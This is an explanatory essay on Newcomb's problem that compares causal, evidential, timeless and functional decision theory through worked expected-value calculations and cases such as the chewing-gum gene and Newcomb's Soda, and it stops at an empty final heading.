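# Timeless Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem: One-Boxing Without Evidential Reasoning

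## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do causal and evidential decision theory disagree about it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the results of its acts are uncertain. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Two principles of choice that look equally sound give opposite advice in it, and philosophers have built rival theories around this conflict. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected result, given the evidence that performing it provides. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a third rule,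 under which an agent chooses as though it were determining the output of the abstract computation that its deliberation carries out. Yudkowsky agrees with evidential theorists about what to choose in Newcomb's problem but rejects their reasons.

### The boxes and the two arguments

A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. You know all of this. In Nozick's original, both boxes were opaque; Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make one transparent for easier exposition, without changing the problem's structure. To prevent you from evading prediction by tossing a coin, Nozick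 also specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that you will let chance decide.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor foresaw two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing rests on expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The predictor almost certainly foresaw your choice, so you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take only the opaque one. By this argument, you should take only the opaque box because doing so has the higher expected utility.

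The case for two-boxing rests on dominance. The million is either already in the box or it is not. If it is, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets you $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing gets you nothing. Either way, two-boxing gets you $1,000 more. As Yudkowsky formulates the principle in *Timeless Decision Theory*, you should prefer A to B if you prefer it given X, prefer it given not-X, and cannot causally affect X by choosing. The last condition is needed because dominance reasoning fails when your choice affects X. A student who reasons "I'll either pass or fail, and either way I'd rather have spent tonight at the cinema" is mistaken, because studying tonight affects whether they pass.

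Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the problem thought that dominance fails here as well. They said the dominance argument assumes that the probability of each state does not vary with the act, whereas a full box is much more probable if you one-box. Schmidtz and Wright remove the dominance by labelling the table's columns "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken". One-boxing then pays a million or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act is better in both columns. If the predictor has a 90% chance of being correct, one-boxing looks far better.

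Two-boxers have a good but limited reply. Dominance reasoning only works if your act does not influence the states in the table. Your act does not influence the contents of the box, but it does influence whether the predictor is correct, because the forecast has already been made and your choice now determines whether it was right. Two-boxing therefore remains dominant, even though the redrawn table doesn't show it. The reply assumes that influence is the right test, which one-boxers dispute.

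### The same case under two formulas

The two theories differ in a single term. Write u(o) for the value of an outcome o. EDT gives an act the value

V(act) = Σ p(o | act) × u(o),

where p(o | act) is the probability of the outcome on the supposition that you learn you have performed the act. CDT gives it the value

U(act) = Σ p(o | do(act)) × u(o).

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It means setting an act from outside, which cuts the act's links to its own causes and leaves its effects in place. Suppose the predictor examined your state of mind last week. That state led to the forecast, and so to the contents of the opaque box, and it also leads to your choice today. It is a common cause of the contents and the choice, which are correlated even though neither causes the other. When you condition on one-boxing, you treat the choice as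 evidence about last week's state and hence about the box. When you apply do(one-boxing), you suppose the choice was set regardless of that state, so it gives you no evidence about the box, and the probability that the box is full doesn't change.

Take a predictor that is right 90% of the time whichever choice people make, and let value be proportional to money. Then:

V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

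V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For CDT, let p be your probability that the opaque box is full. It is the same number in both lines, since neither act can alter it:

U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. Someone who is certain of two-boxing will set p at 0.1, which makes U(two-boxing) $101,000, the same figure that EDT gives. The theories differ on what that person could have expected from leaving the clear box alone, which is $900,000 under EDT and $100,000 under CDT.

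EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. If its accuracy is q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q, so one-boxing is worth more when q is above 0.5005. But the predictor must be this accurate for each choice separately. In a population where nine people in ten two-box, a predictor that always forecast two-boxing would be right 90% of the time, and its opaque box would always be empty. An evidential decision theorist who knew this would take both boxes.

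### Counterfactuals

Philosophers worked out the causal theory before the "do" notation existed, using conditional sentences. The logician Robert Stalnaker read Nozick's essay in 1972 and wrote to the philosopher David Lewis about it. *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker, 1980) proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, the outcome would be S", instead of the conditional probability of S given A. An act can be evidence for a good state without helping to bring it about. Stalnaker thought only "an ostrich" would count that as a reason to act, because it means tampering with the evidence while knowing that the facts won't change. He also accepted the odd-sounding consequence that after taking both boxes, you should bet that you have missed the million, though if you had taken one, you should have bet that you had won it. Choosing differently would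 have changed the fair odds, but not whether the million was there.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the suggestion into a theory. They distinguished two kinds of expected utility. One uses conditional probabilities, and the other uses the probabilities of counterfactuals, meaning propositions of the form "if I were to do a, then c would happen". They argued that a person weighing a major decision rationally asks what would happen if he performed each act, so he should maximise the counterfactual kind. In Newcomb's problem the two differ. The probability that the box is full given one-boxing is 0.9, but the probability that it would be full if you were to one-box is just the probability that it is full, because taking one box would not put anything in it.

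This depends on how one reads the counterfactual. In ordinary speech, one can say "if I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it", and on that reading the million would have been there. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man so obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep that, if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. Such sentences reason backwards from a changed effect to a changed cause. Gibbard and Harper exclude them, even for a predictor that is in fact always right, and *Two-boxing is irrational* allows that they may stipulate the reading they need. But stipulating how to read the conditionals does not show that a chooser should care about them on that reading.

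Later versions of causal decision theory rely less on English grammar. Lewis (1981) had the agent average an act's value over hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on the available acts, weighting each hypothesis by its probability before the choice. James Joyce (1999) put causal and evidential decision theory into one framework, in which they differ over the kind of supposition an agent uses to evaluate an act. He also gave the causal theory a foundation in axioms about preference and belief.

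Under all these versions, the agent takes both boxes only if it is sure of the causal facts. Schmidtz and Wright say that they would two-box if they knew their choice did not affect the opaque box, and would one-box if they could not rule it out. An expected-value calculation supports them. Suppose you give probability c to the hypothesis that your choice somehow causes the matching contents with 90% reliability. If the hypothesis is true, one-boxing yields $799,000 more than two-boxing on average, and if it is false, $1,000 less. A causal decision theorist should then one-box as soon as c exceeds 1 in 800.

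### Nozick's challenge to one-boxers

Nozick's verdict depends on how the predictor works. If your choice caused the earlier prediction, or if the predictor in some sense looked into the future and saw you choosing, he says there is no problem and you take only the opaque box. He assumes instead that the predictor examines you beforehand with complicated apparatus and applies a theory to the state it finds. Against that predictor he takes both boxes. Secondary accounts differ on whether he would one-box against a perfect predictor. In the passage where he gives his verdict, he describes the predictor as almost certainly right, not infallible, and doesn't separately say what he would do if the apparatus never failed.

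Nozick did not expect to convert anyone, and suspected that an adequate solution would go much deeper than his essay. But he thought one should clearly follow dominance in some other cases, several of them medical, where an act is a sign of something bad without causing it. He asked one-boxers who agree about those cases what makes the opaque box different. In one case, retold by Schmidtz and Wright, Joe's father was either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not have it. The disease is associated with a genetic tendency towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but reasons that if he becomes an athlete he is less likely to be Stu's son. Nozick thought it wild to choose a career for that reason, since Joe cannot change who his father was.

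In a note, Nozick mentioned one difference between Newcomb's problem and Joe's case that might matter. The explanation of why the box is full or empty refers to your act, through the predictor's belief about it, whereas no explanation of Joe's genes refers to his career. Nozick left the question of whether this difference matters for a fuller investigation.

In the 1960s, Nozick found that nearly everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. In the 2020 survey of professional philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, 39.0% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes and 31.2% towards taking one. The rest gave some other reply. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 people answered, and 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

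Decision theorists favour two-boxing by a wider margin. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 19 of the 31 decision theorists in the 2009 survey (61.3%) two-boxed and 8 (25.8%) one-boxed. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the 2020 sample two-boxed and 21% one-boxed. Both groups are small and the surveys drew on different populations, so the rise in two-boxing is weak evidence of a trend. Decision theorists may favour two-boxing because they know the arguments better, or because of who goes into the field.

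Nozick came to think that neither camp fully trusts its own argument. In his Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), he varied the sum in the clear box. If it holds one dollar, few two-boxers will risk the million for it, though the dominance argument still applies. Few one-boxers feel comfortable leaving $900,000 there, though with a 99% accurate predictor the evidential calculation favours one-boxing for any sum under $980,000. Nozick proposed giving each act a decision-value, a weighted sum of its causal and evidential expected utilities, and kept this proposal in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*. With equal weights and a 90% accurate predictor, you would one-box until the clear box held $400,000. With the same predictor and the original $1,000, an evidential weight of just over 1 in 800 is enough to make you one-box.

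The proposal fits the way people waver, and Nozick could explain the standing disagreement as one about weights, though he had no theory of what the weights should be. He insisted that they measure the legitimate force of each principle and not merely our doubt about which is correct. He acknowledged that the evidence a choice gives about something it cannot influence must then count for something in Joe's choice of career too, which he had thought absurd in 1969. Anyone who wants to one-box and still let Joe become an academic needs a reason for one-boxing that does not apply to Joe.

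## How does timeless decision theory reach the one-box answer?

Yudkowsky finds such a reason in how the predictor makes its forecast. If the predictor works out your choice by going through the same reasoning you will later use, its forecast and your choice are both results of one calculation. Joe's genes, by contrast, do not result from any calculation of his choice. Timeless decision theory (TDT) adds this idea to Pearl's causal diagrams. The addition is easiest to follow in a case where nobody chooses anything.

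### Two calculators

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Both will compute 678 × 987 at the same moment and display the answer. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected every transistor in both and know that they work. You have not done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You would give each number a probability of about 50% on each screen, but you would be sure that the screens will match.

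An ordinary causal diagram cannot represent these beliefs. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. If two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause, and the correlation should vanish once you know the state of all their common causes. For example, if someone rolls a die and posts the result to Mongolia and Neptune in sealed envelopes, you can learn what is in one envelope by opening the other, unless you already saw the roll. You have already seen everything physical that the two calculators share, so according to the diagram their displays should be independent. The combination "669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune" would then have a probability of 25%, and a ticket paying $100 for it would be worth $25, but nobody sensible would pay even ten cents for that ticket.

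Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the output of the abstract computation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. A computation in this sense includes its input, so 678 × 987 has the same result wherever anyone works it out correctly. "Multiply by 987" is only an algorithm, because its result depends on the input. Your uncertainty about the new node is uncertainty about arithmetic. A reasoner who saw every consequence of its beliefs would not have this uncertainty, but real reasoners have it and must still decide which bets to take. Once you learn the output, from either screen or from a pocket calculator, the displays become independent again, apart from stray faults in the circuits.

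Yudkowsky claims that our uncertainty about a computation follows the same rules of dependence and independence as our uncertainty about a physical cause. He warns against reading the arrows as showing a number physically lighting up a screen, and although he calls the node the "Platonic" output, he does not claim that computations exist in a realm of their own. The bets support his claim about uncertainty, but they only concern belief. TDT also requires you to regard yourself as setting the node when you choose, and the node's usefulness in predicting two screens does not show that you should.

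### The diagram for Newcomb's problem

To get from multiplication to choice, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so that an experimenter can copy it exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenter copies Andy and his surroundings and runs the copy through the problem. If the simulated Andy takes one box, the experimenter puts the million in the opaque box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy hears a recording, the same one that the copy heard, which truthfully informs him that the box is already full or already empty. Then he chooses. The arrows run as follows:

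| Node | Its arrows lead to |
|---|---|
| Andy's state at 7 a.m. | the simulated choice and the actual choice |
| Output of Andy's abstract computation | the simulated choice and the actual choice |
| Simulated choice | the contents of the opaque box |
| Contents of the opaque box | the payoff |
| Actual choice | the payoff |

The second row is the new one, and the argument about the calculators supports it. Someone who had examined Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. but could not work out what he would decide would still expect the two choices to match. There is no arrow from the actual choice to the opaque box, because TDT and CDT agree that nothing Andy does at 8 a.m. physically affects the contents.

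In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of the chooser's predicament, and sees whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be flesh and blood, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Lewis would still take the thousand himself, however reliable the replica, because taking it would not affect whether he got the million. So simulation is not a special case invented to favour one-boxing, and a two-boxer can accept that the predictor runs a copy. The two sides disagree about which node a chooser should vary when comparing options.

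### The procedure

A timeless agent varies the output of its own computation. It supposes that the computation returns "one-box", follows the arrows from that node through every instance of the computation to the payoff, and notes the utility. It does the same for "two-box", then returns the output with the higher utility. This comparison is carried out by the same computation whose output the agent varied, so both Andys act on the answer it returns.

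Yudkowsky gave a compressed formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary he posted online in 2009. In the notation used for the other two theories, an output a has the value

T(a) = Σ p(C = a □→ o | k) × u(o),

where C is the output of the computation now evaluating this formula, k is the rest of the universe as the agent knows it, and "C = a □→ o" means that outcome o would follow if one set the node C to a.

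With a perfect simulation, the simulated Andy and the real Andy make the same choice. If the output is "one-box", the simulated Andy takes only the opaque box, the experimenter fills it, and the real Andy takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. If the output is "two-box", the simulated Andy takes both boxes, the experimenter leaves the opaque box empty, and the real Andy takes both and gets $1,000. The computation returns "one-box" because that output has the higher payoff.

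For an imperfect predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the output of Andy's computation to the prediction and assigns it a probability. If the prediction matches the output 90% of the time, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. EDT gives the same figures, but a timeless agent calculates them differently.

| | What the agent supposes | What it lets vary as a result |
|---|---|---|
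| EDT | It learns that it has performed the act | Everything for which the act is evidence |
| CDT | Something sets the physical act | The effects of the act |
| TDT | Its computation returns this output | Every instance of the computation, every prediction of it, and their effects |

EDT and TDT give the same figures here because, in this diagram, Andy's choice is evidence about the opaque box only through the computation's output. If his choice were also evidence of something that does not depend on that output, EDT would take that evidence into account, but TDT would not.

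The required accuracy is also the same as for EDT, just over 50.05%, and Lewis observed that a very poor replica could reach it. If one draws Yudkowsky's arrow for such a replica, a timeless agent one-boxes against it too. But Yudkowsky says only that replacing certainty with probabilities close to 0 or 1 does not change the theory's advice in the cases he discusses.

None of this requires Andy to change the past. The columnist Martin Gardner proposed a version in which the box holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. The player gets the million if the number is prime, and the predictor has written a prime only if it foresaw one-boxing. Gardner pointed out that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either, since a decision only ever has one value. He would say that decisions determine outcomes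 rather than change them, whether or not the outcome was "already fixed". This answers the argument that you should take both boxes simply because the contents are settled, but not Lewis's argument that the contents would have been the same whichever way the player chose.

### The charge of inconsistency

Yudkowsky's main argument against that last claim concerns Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. Whenever Bob sees a player take only one box, he correctly expects it to contain the million. When his own turn comes, he evaluates his options by cutting the links between his choice and its causes, and concludes that the box would be empty even if he took only that box.

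Yudkowsky first objects that Bob has a diagram that works for everybody else but abandons it for himself, which can cost him money. Suppose the predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of 100 past games, and a third button takes both boxes and also bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if it is. If Bob puts the chance of a full box at 63%, he expects to gain $215 from the bet. He presses the button and loses the $100, because the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. But Bob loses this way only if he ignores what he knows about himself. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a causal agent who foresees its own decision will correctly predict that it gets $1,000, and such an agent would turn down the bet.

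The second, more fundamental objection is that Bob's reasoning is contradictory if he and the simulated Bob carry out the same computation. When he supposes that he one-boxes and the box stays empty, he supposes that this computation returned "two-box" in the simulation and "one-box" in the room. This is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. Yudkowsky holds that people should not evaluate their options by imagining worlds they can see are contradictory.

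Yudkowsky concedes that a timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds. Andy's computation has only one output. If that output is "one-box", the world in which it returned "two-box" was never possible, yet Andy had to consider that world in order to reject it. For Yudkowsky, the difference is that Andy did not know it was impossible. Until someone proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. Similarly, an agent that has not finished deciding can reason about each of its possible outputs, as long as it admits even the slightest chance that further thought will change its answer.

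This makes the difference narrow, because an agent that understands its own theory will have a very good idea of what it will do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which sets out the successor to TDT, considers an agent who is almost certain that she will one-box and 99% certain that the opaque box is full, and says she should still leave the clear box behind. When she asks what would happen if she took both, she supposes that her decision function returned a different output, and under that supposition the opaque box is probably empty. She leaves the clear box because of the rule that the prediction must vary with the output, so her ignorance about her own choice hardly matters. The rule would need a defence even if she knew nothing about what she would choose.

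Causal theorists can also deny that they imagine a contradiction, and Yudkowsky himself gives them the reply. Suppose an outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressed the one-box button for Bob. Bob would leave with nothing, as he calculated. If the force pressed the two-box button for a one-boxer, she would get more from both boxes than from one. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) defines decision counterfactuals this way, as the results of an outside intervention.

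On this reading the charge of contradiction fails. Bob's computation returns "two-box" in both places, and then something overrides the result in one of them, which would be strange but logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two-boxers to someone who imagines a well-functioning calculator displaying 3159 as the sum of 6288 and 1048. That is contradictory only because they stipulate that the calculator works, since a broken one could display 3159.

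It is still fair to ask why Bob should judge his options by what would happen if his hand did something his reasoning had not chosen. Nothing is going to override him, and if he takes one box, it will be because his reasoning led him to. The causal theorist answers that this test isolates what the act itself contributes. Yudkowsky thinks that an agent who wants to know what follows from a decision should suppose that the decision differs, and not just the movement of the hand.

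Yudkowsky also tries to settle the matter by experiment. If a causal theorist takes one box, just once, out of curiosity, he will find a million dollars where he had calculated there would be nothing. The causal theorist can answer that he would have made a different prediction for that round, since the predictor would have foreseen his curiosity. Yudkowsky compares this to a physicist who switches to a rival's predictions on hearing that someone plans an unusual experiment. But both sides already agree that people who take one box find a million in it. They disagree about what those people would have found if they had taken both, and no experiment shows that. Yudkowsky himself says that all three theories correctly predict the results of the agent's actual act and differ only over the acts it does not perform.

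### What TDT leaves unfinished

If the case for one-boxing depends on a rule about which things vary with a computation's output, the theory needs to supply that rule. The rule is clear enough for an exact copy, because the same computation gives the same answer. For anything less, Yudkowsky has only the arrow from the computation to the prediction. He justifies its direction by noting that changing Andy's computation would change the predictor's forecast, but changing the forecast would not change Andy. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspects that the diagrams are the wrong tool for uncertainty about related mathematical claims. He says the arrow should be abandoned if it ever leads an agent to give high probability to worlds the agent could know to be improbable. The theory's treatment of real predictors depends on this makeshift arrow, since many of them will not simulate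 anybody.

The more general difficulty is deciding what else would change if a computation had a different result. For example, 678 × 987 is 669,186, but suppose it had been 669,168. Then 679 × 987 should be 987 more, or 670,155. But its true value is 670,173, and one could equally well keep that value and give up the rule that connects the two products. Arithmetic can't settle which to keep, because the supposition already contradicts arithmetic, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Whoever draws the diagram has to decide. The same problem arises when an agent asks what a predictor would have forecast if the agent's computation had returned something else, and the predictor's calculation is similar but not identical to the agent's. In the 2009 summary, Yudkowsky listed several such gaps, including computations that depend on other computations and computations that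 reason about others without running them. He still thought the position was better than in CDT, where the counterfactuals simply arrive "as mana from heaven".

The 2010 paper also lacks a finished algorithm. Yudkowsky postpones the formal version because he wants to add steps related to ratifiability, the requirement that an act should still look best once you take into account that you have decided on it. The paper then discusses free will and determinism and ends without returning to the algorithm. The 2009 formula and the worked diagrams are enough to derive one-boxing in Andy's case, but readers have no procedure for turning a description of an arbitrary problem into a diagram.

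Functional decision theory (FDT) gave the idea a cleaner formula. In the notation used above, an agent with probabilities P, a graph of dependencies G and observations x gives an act a the value

F(a) = Σ p(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × u(o).

This formula changes CDT's in two ways. It applies the "do" operation to the output of the decision function instead of the physical act. It also uses the agent's observations to help specify which output the agent is setting, whereas CDT uses them to update the agent's probabilities. The 2009 formula still conditioned on the rest of the universe, but this one does not. In the standard problem, the change in how observations are used makes no difference, because the agent sees nothing informative before choosing. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

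FDT still does not specify where the graph comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical statement and returns the agent's probabilities supposing that statement is true. They could not define one, so they make the graph an input to the theory, as causal theorists do with causal structure. They recognise that Pearl explained how to discover causal structure by observation and experiment, but that nobody has done this for dependence on computations. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

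MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, restate the problem as one about knowledge. An evidential agent can learn what it needs to know by watching similar agents choose. A causal agent can, in principle, run a randomised trial, assigning acts to similar agents in a way the predictor could not foresee. MacDermott et al. write that no one can yet say, "even in principle", how an FDT agent would find out what it needs to know. Their model also allows for one-boxing without any dependence on computations. In it, the predictor responds to the agent's decision rule, the standing disposition that produces the act. An agent who chooses among rules by their ordinary physical effects will then one-box, because a different rule would have caused a different forecast.

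Andy can use that argument only until 7 a.m., when the experimenter copies him. Before then, a change in his decision rule would change the simulation by ordinary causation, and a causal theorist would make the change. Afterward, it would alter only the original Andy. If he starts thinking about the problem only at 8 a.m., the reason for one-boxing has to come from the node for the abstract computation, the part of the theory that still lacks a general account.

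For now, people who apply FDT fill in the dependencies by judgement. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) does this for a medical case by asking what would change if one's decision function gave a different output. The answer is usually obvious in a simple story, and it hardly seems open to doubt when the predictor runs an exact simulation. It is much less obvious when the predictor is a human who has talked to you for an hour and is right nine times in ten.

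## How does this differ from evidential reasoning?

In Andy's case, timeless and evidential agents make the same choice and expect the same sum, but they differ over which correlations should count when comparing options. William MacAskill (2019), a philosopher who rejects FDT, sorts the theories this way in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Of the correlations that their act does not cause, CDT agents count none, EDT agents count all, and FDT agents count only those that would be different if the algorithm they are running had a different output. TDT agents count the same ones as FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind these correlations "subjunctive dependence", and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also bases FDT on it.

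### A gene for chewing gum

To separate TDT from EDT, one needs a correlation that does not pass through the agent's computation. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum. Gum itself protects against abscesses. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the gene | 89% | 99% |
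| Does not carry the gene | 8% | 11% |

The case is similar to Joe's choice of career. Philosophers usually use a version in which a lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky changed the example because smoking does cause cancer, and readers find that hard to ignore.

Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of abstainers carry the gene, and that you don't know whether you do. An evidential agent treats its own choice as news about its genes:

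Risk of death if you chew = 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Risk of death if you abstain = 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

The evidential agent therefore abstains. A causal agent uses the same probability of having the gene for both options. If that probability is 50%, chewing carries a 48.5% risk of death and abstaining a 55% risk, so the causal agent chews. It would chew at any other probability too, because gum lowers the death rate with or without the gene.

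A timeless agent also chews. The reason depends on how the correlation could survive once people know about it. Yudkowsky points out that if everyone followed CDT, everyone who had read the research would chew, whether or not they had the gene, and chewing would no longer be evidence of anything. He therefore supposes that the gene affects how people decide. Non-carriers are evidential theorists and avoid gum, while carriers follow another procedure and chew. In his diagram, the gene determines which of two abstract computations a person carries out, but not what either computation returns, and no arrow runs from the outputs to the gene.

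When a timeless agent supposes that its computation returned "abstain", it supposes this for everyone who carries out that computation. If the agent carries the gene, all the other carriers would then abstain too. The same number of people would have the gene, but more of them would die, and abstaining would no longer be a sign of good genes. Yudkowsky says that an evidential agent who hopes to get good news by abstaining imagines its own choice changing while the other carriers keep chewing. He considers this the same as Bob's mistake of imagining that one computation returns different outputs in different places.

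An evidential theorist can reject that charge, because if you learn that you abstained, you can conclude without contradiction that you were running the non-carriers' computation all along. The difference is that an evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about which computation it is running, whereas a timeless agent holds the computation fixed and varies only its output.

### The same numbers, a different answer

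The sums at stake in the gum case differ from those in Newcomb's problem, and someone might one-box and chew gum simply for that reason. Yudkowsky's next example, Newcomb's Soda, rules out that explanation. A clinical trial gives half its subjects Chocolate Soda, which causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half Vanilla Soda, which causes an unconscious desire for vanilla. After drinking your soda, you choose one of the two ice creams. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda receives $1,000,000 after the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who ate each flavor had drunk the matching soda.

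For an evidential agent, eating chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and eating vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. These are the same figures as for one-boxing and two-boxing against a predictor that is right 90% of the time. A causal or timeless agent puts the chance that it drank the Chocolate Soda at 50% whatever it eats, so chocolate is worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000. The timeless agent therefore eats vanilla, even though the evidential calculation favors chocolate by $799,000 and the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential figures are the same.

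Nozick's weighted mixture of the two theories cannot lead you to both one-box and choose vanilla, because any evidential weight large enough to make you one-box also makes you eat chocolate. But when Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem, three of them one-boxed and chose vanilla, though one of these first said chocolate. The fourth two-boxed and chose vanilla. Four people are too few to show how common these choices are, but their answers show that one-boxers need not be reasoning evidentially.

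Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as cases like the gum one. Yudkowsky argues against this by considering what agents would commit to in advance. A causal agent that could make an unbreakable resolution before the predictor examined it would resolve to take one box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill that box. But a causal agent has no reason to resolve to avoid gum, since no resolution can remove a gene. In the soda trial, even an evidential agent would resolve beforehand to eat vanilla, because a resolution made before the assignment is not evidence about which soda it will get. Once it has drunk the soda, the same agent prefers chocolate.

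If they can commit early enough, causal, evidential and timeless agents all choose one box and vanilla. Only the timeless agent makes both choices without committing first. The causal theorist replies that it is reasonable to treat an early resolution and a late choice differently, because only the early resolution influences the predictor. Yudkowsky answers that an evidential agent could excuse its switch to chocolate in the same way, by saying that the early resolution and the late choice provide different evidence. In both problems, an act's payoff doesn't depend on when you decide on it, so he thinks that anyone who rejects one excuse should reject the other.

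The test shows a difference between the problems, which even a causal theorist must recognise. It is less effective as an argument for one-boxing once the forecast has been made, because a causal theorist believes that causal relations matter and news does not, and so has a reason to accept one excuse and reject the other.

### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists can also conclude that you should chew the gum. In the 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the gene must work by making people want gum, and that you can notice this desire, or "tickle", before you choose. In the simplest version, only carriers have the desire. If you notice it, you know you have the gene, and your chance of dying is 89% if you chew and 99% if you don't. If you don't notice it, you know you lack the gene, and the chances are 8% and 11%, so chewing is better in both cases. Chewing is still correlated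 with the gene in the population, but you learn nothing new about your genes from your own choice.

Yudkowsky designed the soda trial so that the drinkers cannot detect their new desire. Eells also addressed such cases by having the agent make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about itself, and reconsider, repeating this until the decision settles. If you lean towards chocolate, you probably drank the Chocolate Soda, and once you have allowed for that, vanilla pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky objects that the agent must assign probabilities to its own decisions and sometimes revise them sharply, and that the process is not guaranteed to end.

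Eells concluded that the defence also favours two-boxing. The predictor worked from your state of mind, so once you know your own beliefs, desires and leanings, your final act tells you nothing more about what the predictor saw, and taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000. Most decision theorists then thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted this in the defence's favour. But Yudkowsky wants a theory that recommends both chewing gum and one-boxing. Evidential theorists who accept the defence chew gum but two-box, and those who reject it one-box but abstain from gum. He says that one could apply the defence to the gum and not to the boxes, but that nobody has formalised a rule for doing so or explained why one should.

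Yudkowsky's example of two calculators suggests an explanation, at least for exact simulations. Someone can know how a machine works without knowing its answer, and Andy could likewise know all his beliefs and desires without knowing what he will decide. If he leans towards two boxes and then reconsiders, the simulated Andy did the same, so his choice remains evidence about the opaque box until it is final. A gene, by contrast, does not change when he reconsiders. An evidential theorist could use this difference to one-box against a simulation and still chew gum, without adding a node for the abstract computation. The two theories would then differ little in practice, mostly in cases like the soda trial, where people cannot observe the relevant cause in themselves.

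The statistician Radford Neal doubts the defence for another reason. Eells assumed that a common cause could affect a rational person's beliefs and desires but not their decision rule. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal replies that this assumption requires everybody to have worked out the correct decision theory, and decades of argument about Newcomb's problem show that many people haven't. In his version of the smoking case, everyone wants to smoke equally and the lesion affects only which decision rule people use, so people with the lesion have no special desire to smoke that they could notice.

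Yudkowsky's gene works in the same way. But knowing which decision rule you follow can serve as a tickle. An evidential agent who recognises that it is one can infer that it lacks the gene. It then chews, because the death rate among people without the gene is 8% for those who chew and 11% for those who don't.

### Predictors that don't simulate you

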